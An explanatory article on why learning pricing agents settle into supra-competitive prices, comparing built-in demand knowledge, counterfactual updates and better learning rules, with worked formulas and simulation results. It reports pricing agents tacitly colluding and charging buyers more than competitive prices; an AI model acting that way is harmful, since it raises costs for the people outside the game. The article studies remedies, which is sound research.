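# Built-in knowledge versus learning from reward alone: which keeps AI agents out of bad equilibria?

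## How learning agents reach outcomes nobody wanted, and what can be built into them

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs, called agents, that learn from experience while other agents around them do the same. Agents that set prices in the same market, bid in the same auction or drive on the same road can settle into stable patterns that none of their designers intended. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would build knowledge into each agent, such as the fact that customers buy less as prices rise or that a car needs a certain distance to stop. Others expect more from better learning methods or from changing the rules the agents operate under.

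The standard example comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues placed two pricing programs in a simulated market and gave each a single objective, its own profit. The programs could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate. They still learned to set prices well above the competitive level, and on average they captured about 85 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned.

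### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Each seller in the experiment offers one product, which costs 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and the share of buyers who choose product $i$ follows a standard formula, logit demand:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

A seller that charges more than its rival therefore loses customers gradually, not all at once. Its profit in a round is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. In each round, both sellers simultaneously pick one of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, then see what the other charged.

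The profit is the agent's reward, the number it receives after each action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent can face. Here a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations. The agent has to try a new price to find out whether it is profitable, so it sometimes picks one at random, which is called exploration. Calvano and colleagues had both sellers choose almost entirely at random at the start, then gradually reduced the randomness towards zero.

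The sellers learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and usually picks the highest. The estimates fill a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. When the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, earns $\pi$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it revises one cell:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

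The learning rate $\alpha$ (0.15 in the main experiment) is the weight given to new experience over the old estimate. The discount factor $\delta$ (0.95) makes a profit one round from now worth 95 percent of the same profit today. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the best entry for the next situation is 6.00. The new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 5.15. The other 3,374 cells don't change, so the seller learns nothing about the prices it did not charge. This is learning from reward alone, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour only from the payoffs of actions it took, with no supplied model of the environment.

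Learning one cell at a time is slow. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each choice of settings and stopped a session once neither policy had changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point, which took 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the sellers kept between 70 and 90 percent of the possible extra profit. The figure was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. The slowness does not protect buyers permanently, because newer learners can be faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that one of them, soft actor-critic, reaches collusive pricing in the same market within about 50,000 rounds, though only in some runs.

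Evidence from real markets is more limited but points the same way. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports a finding by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. In local markets with two competitors, margins rose by 28 percent once both had adopted pricing software, while margins at local monopolies did not change.

### How high is too high

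Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark, and here it is the Nash price. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. In a single round of this market, the only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.473. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925. By the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.223 per round when both charge the Nash price and about 0.337 when both charge the monopoly price. But if one seller charges 1.925, the other can earn roughly 0.41 by dropping its price to about 1.66, so the monopoly price is not an equilibrium in a single round. Regardless of its cause, any price above the Nash price is supra-competitive.

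The collusion index places an observed average price $\bar p$ between the two benchmarks:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar p - p^{\text{Nash}}}{p^{\text{monopoly}} - p^{\text{Nash}}}$$

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) reports an average price of 1.6461 for neural-network learners in the same market, which gives an index of (1.6461 − 1.4729) / (1.9250 − 1.4729), or 0.38. The index is higher for the original Q-learning sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a mean of 0.668 across 1,024 newly trained pairs of these sellers, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

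That result agrees with the 85 percent of 2020, though it may look weaker. Calvano and colleagues calculated their index from profits, not prices, and joint profit barely changes close to the monopoly price, so sellers can stop well short of that price and still collect most of the gain. For example, two sellers who both charge 1.775 earn about 0.322 each, which is 87 percent of the way from Nash profit to monopoly profit. The price and profit indexes can also diverge. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that in a market with four sellers, agents running on one small language model drifted to prices above the monopoly level, where buyers pay more and sellers gain nothing from the excess.

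The index has "collusion" in its name, but researchers still dispute whether the Q-learning sellers collude in the usual economic sense, which means keeping prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts. The sellers may simply have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

### Why theory does not settle where the agents end up

In a single round, we would expect sellers to charge the Nash price, but repeated rounds add other equilibria. Suppose each seller charges the monopoly price of 1.925 as long as both have always done so, and switches permanently to the Nash price of 1.473 if either departs from it. With a discount factor of 0.95, earning 0.337 in every round is worth about 6.7 today. A seller that undercuts earns 0.41 once and 0.223 per round from then on, which is worth about 4.6. Undercutting is therefore less profitable, so the monopoly price is an equilibrium of the repeated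 game. According to Calvano and colleagues, this threat stops working at a discount factor of about 0.4, far below the 0.95 their sellers used.

The same threat can support prices other than 1.925, such as 1.6 or 1.7, and charging 1.473 in every round regardless of history is also an equilibrium. More generally, the folk theorem of game theory shows that a wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. It does not predict which outcome a pair of learners will reach.

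Bichler and colleagues conclude that no comprehensive theory predicts when learning algorithms will reach an equilibrium, cycle or behave chaotically. Q-learning is proven to converge to the best policy for a single agent in an environment whose workings stay fixed. A rival that is also learning breaks that condition, because the profit from a given price changes as the rival's policy changes. Calvano and colleagues therefore had no guarantee that their two sellers would settle, and could only check afterwards. The sellers started out as identical programs, but only 28 percent of sessions ended with both charging the same constant price. In another 37 percent the prices were constant but different, and in the rest they cycled. About half the sessions ended with each seller playing a best response to the other, so the "equilibria" that learners settle into are often just stable outcomes, in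 which an agent may not be doing as well as it could.

### Undesirable for whom

High prices benefit the sellers and hurt the buyers, who are not players in the game. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "collusion" for cases like this, where agents cooperate and others would rather they did not. They contrast it with conflict, in which agents with different goals reach an outcome where one of them could be made better off without making the others worse off.

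Such conflict typically comes from a social dilemma, in which selfish incentives work against the collective good. Each boat on a shared lake gains by catching more fish, but if they all do so, the stock collapses. Defection, which here means taking more than the stock can sustain, harms the agents themselves. Agents can also fail to coordinate when their interests don't conflict. For example, two cars trying to avoid a crash may swerve to the same side of the road.

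The pricing game is a social dilemma for the sellers, because each gains by undercutting the other but both lose when both undercut. They cooperate by keeping prices high, which harms buyers, so the Nash outcome is desirable in this market even though it is the one to avoid in the lake fishery. A built-in disposition to cooperate that rescues a fishery could therefore do damage among competing sellers, and whether such knowledge counts as working depends on whose losses are considered.

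Physical machines can also cause harm long before their behavior settles. A car that explores at random can hit something, whereas a pricing program that does so loses some profit.

### Where knowledge can enter

Built-in knowledge, or a structural prior, is anything about the world, other agents or right conduct that a designer puts into an agent before or apart from its own reward experience. Hardly any agent has none, so the contrast between built-in knowledge and learning from reward alone is one of degree. Calvano and colleagues, for example, describe their sellers as having no prior knowledge of the environment. Yet they based the list of 15 prices on the Nash and monopoly prices, which they had computed beforehand, and filled the starting table with the payoffs that each price would earn against a rival choosing at random. These choices did not create the result, since the profit gain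 stayed above 60 percent when the list was extended further down and above 70 percent with other starting tables.

Designers can put knowledge into an agent in five main places: the update rule, a model of the environment, limits on its actions, the reward, and pretraining or instructions.

A designer can build knowledge into the agent's update rule. A Q-learning seller that charges 1.70 revises only its estimate for that price. If it knew the demand formula and saw the rival's price, it could calculate what each of the other 14 prices would have earned and revise those estimates too. This is called a counterfactual update. It changes only how much the agent learns from each round, not its goal or the prices it can choose.

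A seller can instead use a model of its market to calculate prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that assume their sales change with their own price along a straight line, fit that line to their own records, and charge the price it predicts will be most profitable. The designer chooses the straight-line form, and the data determine its slope and intercept. The model is misspecified because it leaves out competitors' prices. Misspecification means that what a designer gives an agent doesn't match the situation the agent is in.

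Limits on actions are most common where mistakes have physical consequences. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruise control system whose designers used the equations of motion and a required gap between vehicles to define a set of safe states, and kept the learner's exploration within it. A component that blocks dangerous actions in this way is called a shield.

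Designers can also build knowledge into the reward. Hammond and colleagues cite agents with inequity aversion, which lose some reward when payoffs are unequal and therefore cooperate more in social dilemmas. This preference changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Potential-based shaping is a more cautious technique that leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$ for apparent progress and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is again a discount factor. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel so that the best policy stays the same even if the scores are wrong, and only the speed of learning changes.

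Language-model agents, which use a pretrained language model to make decisions from written instructions, start with a great deal of knowledge. Lee's sellers were given a short text stating the goal of long-run profit, the number of firms, the unit cost and the permitted price range. It didn't include a demand formula or mention undercutting or coordination. Whatever the models knew or assumed about these in the first round came from pretraining, and no designer had selected it for the task.

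Where knowledge is built into an agent matters most when the knowledge is wrong. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) gave a learner the same facts (an agent can pick up a key, a key opens a door) in three forms: as extra observations, as a mask that blocks pointless actions, and as shaping rewards. With correct facts, the mask raised a measure of learning speed from 0.39 to 0.69 and shaping raised it to 0.65, while the extra observations hardly helped. When Syed corrupted the facts, shaping fell back to about the level of an agent with no added knowledge. The mask left the learner worse off than that, because it now blocked 82 percent of the chances to pick up the key or open the door. An agent can unlearn a misleading hint, but it cannot try an action that its designer has forbidden. That difference is general, although the numbers come from small, single-agent grid worlds and will not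 carry over to markets.

### Three views of the remedy

The first view is that agents reach bad outcomes because they don't know things their designers know, so designers should build that knowledge in. This follows a suggestion at the end of Calvano and colleagues' paper that researchers try algorithms with some economic structure in them. A second view blames Q-learning in particular and recommends a better learner. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) finds that many simple algorithms reach Nash prices, or prices next to them, learning only from their own profits. The third view is that the agents can stay as they are if someone changes the feedback they receive or the rules of the market. Banerjee, for example, guaranteed a block of customers to any seller that cut its price far enough, which closed about 47 percent of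 the gap between the learned price and the Nash price.

The three overlap at the update rule. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) summarises a comparison by Asker and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers ended at competitive prices when they got feedback on every possible price, and above competitive prices when they got feedback only on the price they had charged. The result supports built-in knowledge if sellers work out the payoffs from prices they didn't charge using what they know about demand, but it supports changing the feedback if a platform reports those payoffs to them.

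## The case for building knowledge in

An agent settles on an action when it expects less from every alternative. If those expectations are wrong and the agent never tries the alternatives again, its rewards will not correct them. For example, two sellers can stay at a high price because each underestimates what it would earn at the next lower price, where it would take all of the other's customers. A seller that knew something about demand could correct its estimate without charging the lower price, and the high price would stop being stable. On this view, bad equilibria persist because agents never learn what their untried actions would have earned, and a little true knowledge is enough to correct their estimates.

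Banchio and Mantegazza note in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) that the idea of a Nash equilibrium assumes each player can work out what a different action would have earned while the others' actions stay fixed. A Q-learning seller cannot do this, so it would be surprising if it reliably found the Nash price.

### Three ways to revise an estimate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes measured how much the missing calculation matters. Their market is simpler than the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 each to make, and each seller picks one of 100 equally spaced prices from 0.01 to 10. All buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Nobody pays more than 10, so the monopoly price is 10. Total demand is one unit, and a seller that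 charges $p$ and sells a quantity $q$ earns $(p-2)\,q$. Because the price grid is coarse, there are two Nash prices, 2.03 and 2.13. Two sellers at 2.13 earn about 0.065 each, and a seller that undercut to 2.03 would earn only 0.03.

The sellers give no weight to future profits and have no memory of earlier prices, so neither can punish the other for undercutting. High prices in this market must therefore have another cause. Each seller keeps one estimate $W(p)$ per price and always charges the price with the highest estimate. Asker and colleagues drew the starting estimates at random between 10 and 20. Since no seller can earn more than 8 in a round, every price at first earns less than its estimate, and the seller moves on to another one. The high starting estimates thus replace random exploration.

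The experiment varies only the update rule. Let $p^*$ be the price the seller charged, $q$ the quantity it sold and $r$ the rival's price. The learning rate is 0.1.

The own-action rule is learning from reward alone. It is the Q-learning update without the term for future profits:

$$W_{\text{new}}(p^*) = 0.9\,W_{\text{old}}(p^*) + 0.1\,(p^*-2)\,q$$

Under the full counterfactual rule, the seller applies the same formula to every price $p$, with the profit $\pi(p,r)$ it would have earned against the rival's price:

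$$W_{\text{new}}(p) = 0.9\,W_{\text{old}}(p) + 0.1\,\pi(p,r)$$

The downward-demand rule works without the rival's price or the demand curve. The seller knows only its cost, the quantity it sold, and that a higher price never sells more than a lower one. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, a longer paper on the same experiments, write the rule as a pair of formulas to use alongside the ordinary update for $p^*$. For prices above $p^*$:

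$$W_{\text{new}}(p) = 0.9\,W_{\text{old}}(p) + 0.1\,\min\{(p-2)\,q,\; W_{\text{old}}(p)\}$$

For prices below $p^*$:

$$W_{\text{new}}(p) = 0.9\,W_{\text{old}}(p) + 0.1\,\max\{(p-2)\,q,\; W_{\text{old}}(p)\}$$

At a higher price $p$, the seller would have sold at most $q$ and earned at most $(p-2)\,q$, so it lowers any estimate above that ceiling. At a lower price $p$, it would have sold at least $q$, so $(p-2)\,q$ is a floor, and the seller raises any estimate below it. For prices below cost, the ceiling and floor swap, because each extra sale adds to the loss.

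### One round by hand

Suppose a seller's highest estimate is 19.8, for the price 6.06. It charges that price, the rival charges 4.05, and the seller sells nothing.

Under the own-action rule, the estimate for 6.06 falls from 19.8 to 17.82. If the estimate for 7.07 was 15, it doesn't change, so the seller may well charge 7.07 a few rounds later even though nobody bought at 6.06.

Under the downward-demand rule, the seller can conclude that it would have sold nothing at 7.07 either. The profit ceiling at that price is (7.07 − 2) × 0 = 0, so the estimate falls from 15 to 13.5. The same 10 percent cut applies to all 39 prices above 6.06 and to the 20 prices below cost, which can't make a profit at any volume. The 40 prices from 2.03 to 5.96 keep their estimates, since selling nothing at 6.06 is no evidence about them.

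Under the full counterfactual rule, all 100 estimates change. The seller knows that 3.95 would have undercut the rival and earned 1.95, so an estimate of 15 for that price falls to about 13.69. An estimate of 15 for any price above 4.05 falls to 13.5. After 40 rounds, the random starting values carry only 1.5 percent of the weight, and the seller ranks prices by what they would have earned against the rival's recent prices. A seller using the own-action rule would need 40 rounds at each price to reduce the weight of the starting values that much.

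A successful round is less informative. If the seller charges 6.06 and its rival charges more, the seller sells one unit and the ceiling for 7.07 is 5.07, so an estimate of 15 for that price drops only to about 14. The downward-demand rule doesn't change the estimates for lower prices until they have fallen below the floor. Early in learning, it therefore mostly lowers the estimates for high prices, which steers both sellers towards low ones.

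### What happened in the simulations

Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations per rule, which differed only in the starting values.

| Update rule | Lowest price | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own action only | 5.06 | 7.33 | 8.34 | 9.14 | 10.00 | about 4,600 |
| Downward-sloping demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.84 | about 500 or fewer |
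| Full counterfactual | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | about 105 |

The median collusion index, measured from the Nash price of 2.13, falls from 0.79 under the own-action rule to 0 under either of the other rules. The most collusive run with the downward-demand rule has an index of 0.22, well below the least collusive run without it.

The sellers needed to know very little. A designer rarely has an accurate demand function, but can be fairly sure that customers won't buy more because the price went up. Asker and colleagues argue in the longer paper that even a simple shopkeeper reasons this way, and they expect a sophisticated pricing program to do so too. They place real programs somewhere between the own-action and full counterfactual rules, depending on a firm's data and how much it invests in the design. If they are right, experiments with pure own-action learners overstate the danger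 from real pricing software.

### How sellers get stuck without the knowledge

One own-action run ended with both sellers at 8.89. For more than 1,100 rounds, every price one seller charged earned less than the seller's estimate for it, so its estimates only fell. The two sellers then happened to match prices 22 times before they stopped changing prices in round 1,645. At 8.89 they split the market and earned about 3.45 each. Either could have earned 6.79 by dropping one step to 8.79.

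Neither seller did, because by then its estimate for 8.79 was below 3.45. Unlucky timing alone can lower an estimate that far. If a seller starts with an estimate of 15 and charges 8.79 in 14 rounds when its rival happens to be cheaper, the estimate falls to 3.43. The seller will not try 8.79 again, even though the rival has since raised its price to 8.89.

The process also favours high prices. Two sellers stop moving once they meet at a price where half the profit exceeds all their remaining estimates. Half the profit is 3.45 at a price of 8.89 but only about 0.52 at 3.04, so falling estimates will drop below it at a high price first.

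In the longer paper, Asker and colleagues prove that the contrast holds more generally. If sellers put no weight on the future, any constant pair of prices that full counterfactual learners settle on must be a Nash equilibrium. This is because, while the rival's price stays fixed, the estimate for every price moves towards its true profit against that rival, so if a better reply exists, its estimate eventually becomes the highest. Own-action learners, by contrast, have some chance of settling at any price on the grid, provided their starting values are varied enough. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a stronger result for markets where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. In these markets, full counterfactual learners reach the Nash price from any starting point without exploring, and then stay there.

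Banchio and Mantegazza describe a related trap that doesn't depend on optimistic starting values. Suppose, for example, that two sellers with no costs can each charge either 0.5 or 2, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. They earn 1 each if both charge 2 and 0.625 each if both charge 0.5, while a seller that undercuts alone earns 1.25. When both charge 2, an occasional experiment with 0.5 looks profitable, so one of them switches. The other loses its customers and soon follows. Both now earn 0.625, so their estimates of the profit from charging 0.5 drop. Their estimates for 2 hardly change, because they rarely charge 2 during the price war and learned most of what they know about it when the rival also charged 2. Charging 2 looks attractive again, and both return to it.

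With counterfactual updates, each seller would learn in every round of the price war that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2 would collapse and it would stay at 0.5. Banchio and Mantegazza conclude that the problem comes from learning about some actions faster than others, and that counterfactuals remove it by making the speeds equal. They extend the proof to the 100-price market, where sellers using counterfactual updates end at 2.03 or 2.13.

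### Could exploration do the same job?

The most direct objection to the 2022 result is in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), where Calvano, Calzolari and two co-authors respond to an earlier version of the work and attribute the high prices to the optimistic starting values. They simulated a similar market with a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. Own-action sellers with optimistic starting values again set high prices. But when the sellers started from neutral values and explored at random, they almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, even though they had no knowledge of demand.

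Asker and colleagues had also tried random exploration, with less success. They let own-action sellers explore for 10,000 rounds, about twice as long as those sellers took to settle without it. At the highest exploration setting, about 40 percent of choices were still random at the end, the median price was 4.15, and the worst run still reached 10. But they added exploration to the optimistic starting values instead of replacing them, so their test doesn't answer the objection.

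The drop from 8.34 to 2.13 is therefore best read as the benefit of built-in knowledge to a learner that explores badly. A learner that explores well may not need that knowledge in such a simple market. But exploring well can be difficult. In a social dilemma where defecting is only slightly better than cooperating, Banchio and Mantegazza calculate that Q-learners would have to act at random about 70 percent of the time to be sure of finding the better action. Xu and Zhao prove that own-action sellers without memory reach the Nash price if they keep exploring, but the time this takes increases very rapidly as the discount factor rises. The downward-demand rule loses no sales, because the seller can revise its estimates for prices without charging them.

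### What remains when sellers value the future

In the longer paper, Asker and colleagues also gave their sellers the discount factor and one-round memory that Calvano and colleagues used. The sellers chose from a coarser grid of 25 prices, on which the highest Nash price is 2.51. The median price was 10 under the own-action rule, 7.50 under the downward-demand rule and 6.25 with full counterfactuals. Compared with the own-action rule, the downward-demand rule removed a third of the excess over the Nash price, and full counterfactuals removed half. When sellers put no weight on the future, the median run had no excess under either of these two rules. The worst runs under the downward-demand rule still reached the monopoly price.

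Knowing demand gives these sellers only part of what they need to estimate. For them, the value of an untried price is this round's profit plus the discounted value of the situation that price leads to. The demand function gives the profit exactly, but not how the rival will react next round. Sellers who have settled never visit the situation that follows an undercut, so their estimate of its value still comes from the starting values and whatever they tried early on.

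A small error there is enough to keep prices high. Two sellers at 6.25 earn 2.125 each per round, which is worth 42.5 at a discount factor of 0.95. A seller that undercuts by one step to 5.84 would earn 3.84 in the current round. But if it values the situation after an undercut at less than about 40.7, it will stay at 6.25, even though it has calculated the immediate profit correctly.

Theoretical results fit this explanation. Xu and Zhao's proof allows sellers to value future profit as long as they have no memory. Without memory, every price leads to the same situation, so future profit cancels out when sellers compare prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of learners, which they naturally model as seeing the payoff of every action, ends close to the Nash price. Q-learners fall outside this class because they will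 accept a lower profit now for a higher one later.

Counterfactual knowledge works better in combination with other measures. When Asker and colleagues added random exploration to the sellers that value the future, the median price fell to 4.59 with full counterfactuals but only to 9.58 without them. With a third seller in the market, the medians were 3.34 and 9.17. The downward-demand rule alone gave a median of 7.50 with two sellers, so it lowered prices more than adding a competitor to a market of own-action learners did.

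The advantage shrinks again once the sellers leave the simulation they trained in. Asker and colleagues trained pairs of sellers in a slightly different market, then matched sellers from different pairs for 10,000 rounds. During training, the mean price was 9.08 for own-action sellers and 3.91 for full counterfactual ones. Against unfamiliar rivals, and without further learning, the means were about 4.7 and 3.1. The gap narrowed mostly because the own-action sellers' high prices had depended on a partner that learned alongside them. When the sellers kept learning and demand also changed, the gap was smaller still, at 4.76 against 3.94. If a firm trains its software offline, built-in knowledge may therefore lower its prices by less than it did in training, because there is less overpricing to remove.

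### How far the result extends

A market where the cheapest seller takes everything particularly suits the downward-demand rule, because a seller that is undercut sells nothing and can mark down its profit estimates for every higher price towards zero. Asker and colleagues also tried logit demand, in which customers leave gradually. When sellers put no weight on the future, the median price was 8.59 under the own-action rule, 2.89 under the downward-demand rule and 2.53, the Nash price, with full counterfactuals. The downward-demand rule still achieved most of the benefit, but its worst run ended at 9.60, above the monopoly price of roughly 9.3. This is probably because the rule's ceilings on profit are looser when the seller knows that demand falls as price rises but not how steeply. A seller with half the market at a price of 5 earns 1.50, and the rule would still allow for a profit of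 3.50 at a price of 9.

Results vary similarly in other markets. When firms chose quantities instead of prices, full counterfactual learners always reached the Nash outcome, with a market price of 4.67, while own-action learners reached a median price of 5.84. With more competitors, the knowledge can become nearly unnecessary. In the original market, the share of own-action runs that ended above the Nash price fell from 100 percent with two sellers to about 20 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. Under logit demand, however, the share was still 72 percent with four sellers and 61 percent with six.

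In most of these experiments both sellers use the same rule, but Asker and colleagues also paired a full counterfactual seller with an own-action seller, with neither putting any weight on the future. In the original market, the full counterfactual seller undercut the other until both charged 2.13. Under logit demand, the median prices were 3.69 for the full counterfactual seller and 4.10 for the own-action seller, much closer to the Nash price of 2.53 than to the 8.59 that two own-action sellers reached. One full counterfactual seller can therefore lower both sellers' prices, though some runs still ended above 7.

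Accurate counterfactuals can even reduce competition when a game has several quite different equilibria. Xu and Zhao cite an experiment by Decarolis and colleagues on an auction with three unequal bidders, where updating all the estimates made bidders compete less than updating only one. The proofs that learners reach the Nash price don't establish which equilibrium they will reach when there are several.

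Finally, the sellers' built-in knowledge was correct in all these experiments. Demand did slope downward, and the full counterfactual sellers had the exact demand function. A seller with a wrong model would revise its estimates for untried prices just as quickly, but towards the wrong values. Baek and colleagues show that firms can end up above the Nash price because their demand model leaves out their competitors.

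## The case for a better learner instead of built-in knowledge

One reason to improve how agents learn, instead of giving them more built-in knowledge, is that a seller without a model of demand cannot have a wrong one. A more general argument, from the history of AI, is that built-in knowledge helps at first but later hinders progress. In market simulations, many learners that know nothing about demand still reach competitive prices, which suggests that particular learning rules, rather than a lack of knowledge, cause other learners to fail.

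### The lesson from chess and Go

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the general argument. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. In the pattern he describes, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which improves for a while and then stops. Eventually a rival approach overtakes it by using far more computation for search and learning. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.

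Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods likewise beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He concludes that designers should stop giving programs simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only the methods that let a program discover such things.

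DeepMind's Go programs are the usual example. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then used almost the same method to beat leading programs at chess and shogi.

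In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to AI in general. They expect the next agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own interactions instead of from human data. The agents' rewards would come from measurable effects on the world, not from a person's opinion of their answers.

### What the Go programs still had

AlphaZero learned without human games, but not from reward alone. Its designers gave it the rules of each game and a search procedure. The rules let it work out the position after any sequence of moves without playing them, and the search procedure chose which sequences to examine. The full counterfactual sellers in Asker and colleagues' study could similarly calculate the profit from prices they never charged. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of each game and played about as well as AlphaZero, so a program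 can learn much of what the rules supply, although MuZero still relied on a built-in search procedure.

A similar, more recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that Silver and Sutton build on. It combines a pretrained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. It practised against a formal proving system, which checks each step by fixed rules.

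None of this contradicts Sutton, who wants search and learning built in. He also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same filter to every part of an image. He objects to building in detailed human theories of a subject. The rule that raising a price never increases sales is arguably closer to convolution than to such a theory, since it is simple and true of almost every market, so someone who accepts Sutton's argument could still build it into a pricing program.

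The Go results also carry over poorly to markets. Two programs that improve by playing each other at Go cannot both win, whereas two sellers can both earn more at buyers' expense if both charge more. A better learner is better at pursuing its own reward, which need not bring prices down in a market. The case for a better learner therefore needs evidence from markets.

### Learners that drop poor prices

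Part of that evidence is a proof about mean-based learners. Let $u_s(a)$ be the profit that price $a$ would have earned in round $s$ against the price the rival charged, whether or not the seller chose $a$. The average up to round $t$ is:

$$\bar u_t(a) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} u_s(a)$$

A mean-based learner almost stops charging prices that would have done clearly worse on average than some other price. Formally, if another price's average payoff is more than $\gamma_t$ above that of price $a$, the learner picks $a$ with probability at most $\gamma_t$, where $\gamma_t$ shrinks to zero over time.

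A seller can do this without knowing what every price would have earned, because it can estimate the averages from its own profits. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem, assigns each price a probability, picks a price at random according to those probabilities, and divides the profit by the probability of the price it picked. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of charging 1.50, does so, and earns 0.30. It credits that price with 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 for the round, and with 0 in every round when it charges something else. If 1.50 would earn 0.30 in every round, its credits average 5 percent of 6, which is 0.30. Dividing by the probability gives extra weight to profits from prices the seller rarely tries. On average, this removes the unequal learning speeds that Banchio and Mantegazza blamed for high prices, and it requires no knowledge of demand.

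In their work on online optimisation, Bichler and colleagues prove that when all sellers are mean-based, they eventually choose almost only prices that survive repeated elimination of dominated options. In the symmetric markets they study, those prices are at or close to the Nash price. The proof also holds when profits are noisy and when sellers enter at different times.

The proof doesn't establish how quickly the algorithm converges, and the version of Exp3 it covers reduces its exploration so slowly that Bichler and colleagues consider it impractical. For most of their experiments, they used faster algorithms that have no such guarantee. These also settled close to Nash prices over 250,000 rounds under three kinds of demand, except when an algorithm called UCB played against a copy of itself. Later work found the same exception.

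### How high prices eliminate themselves

Nisan and Zerah consider the mean-based condition too fragile. For example, multiplicative weights, a common algorithm, stops being mean-based if its learning rate falls over time, as it does in most practical versions. They replace the condition with a weaker one, which requires a learner to avoid only actions that have almost always been worse than some particular alternative.

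In their definition, action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated by action $a'$ up to round $t$ if $a$ would have done at least as well as $a'$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that in the long run it plays $\delta$-dominated actions in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, on average, whatever its opponents do.

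The theorem covers any finite game in which all players are domination-avoiding. If repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions would remove an action, the share of rounds in which anyone plays it falls to zero. An action is strictly dominated when a single alternative earns more against everything the opponents might still do.

A three-price version of the market used by Calvano and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose each seller can charge only 1.50, 1.70 or 1.90. The demand formula gives these profits per round:

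| Own price | Rival charges 1.50 | Rival charges 1.70 | Rival charges 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.234 | 0.316 | 0.374 |
| 1.70 | 0.198 | 0.304 | 0.400 |
| 1.90 | 0.136 | 0.231 | 0.337 |

A price of 1.70 earns more than 1.90 whatever the rival charges, so a domination-avoiding seller stops charging 1.90 except in a vanishing share of rounds. At first 1.70 is not dominated, because it is the best reply to a rival at 1.90. But as the rival also abandons 1.90, the rounds in which 1.70 beats 1.50 become rare. Soon 1.50 has been better almost every time, and both sellers drop 1.70 too. They end at 1.50 and earn 0.234 each, less than the 0.337 each would have earned if both had stayed at 1.90.

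Each seller only drops prices that keep doing worse, without carrying out this reasoning or needing to know the table. As one seller drops prices, more of its rival's prices start doing worse, and the rival drops those in turn. Nisan and Zerah prove that this process works on any finite list of prices in this kind of market, as long as the list spans the Nash price. Two domination-avoiding sellers spend almost all rounds within two price steps of the Nash price. On the 15-price list of Calvano and colleagues, two steps are about 0.08, so the collusion index could not stay above about 0.17.

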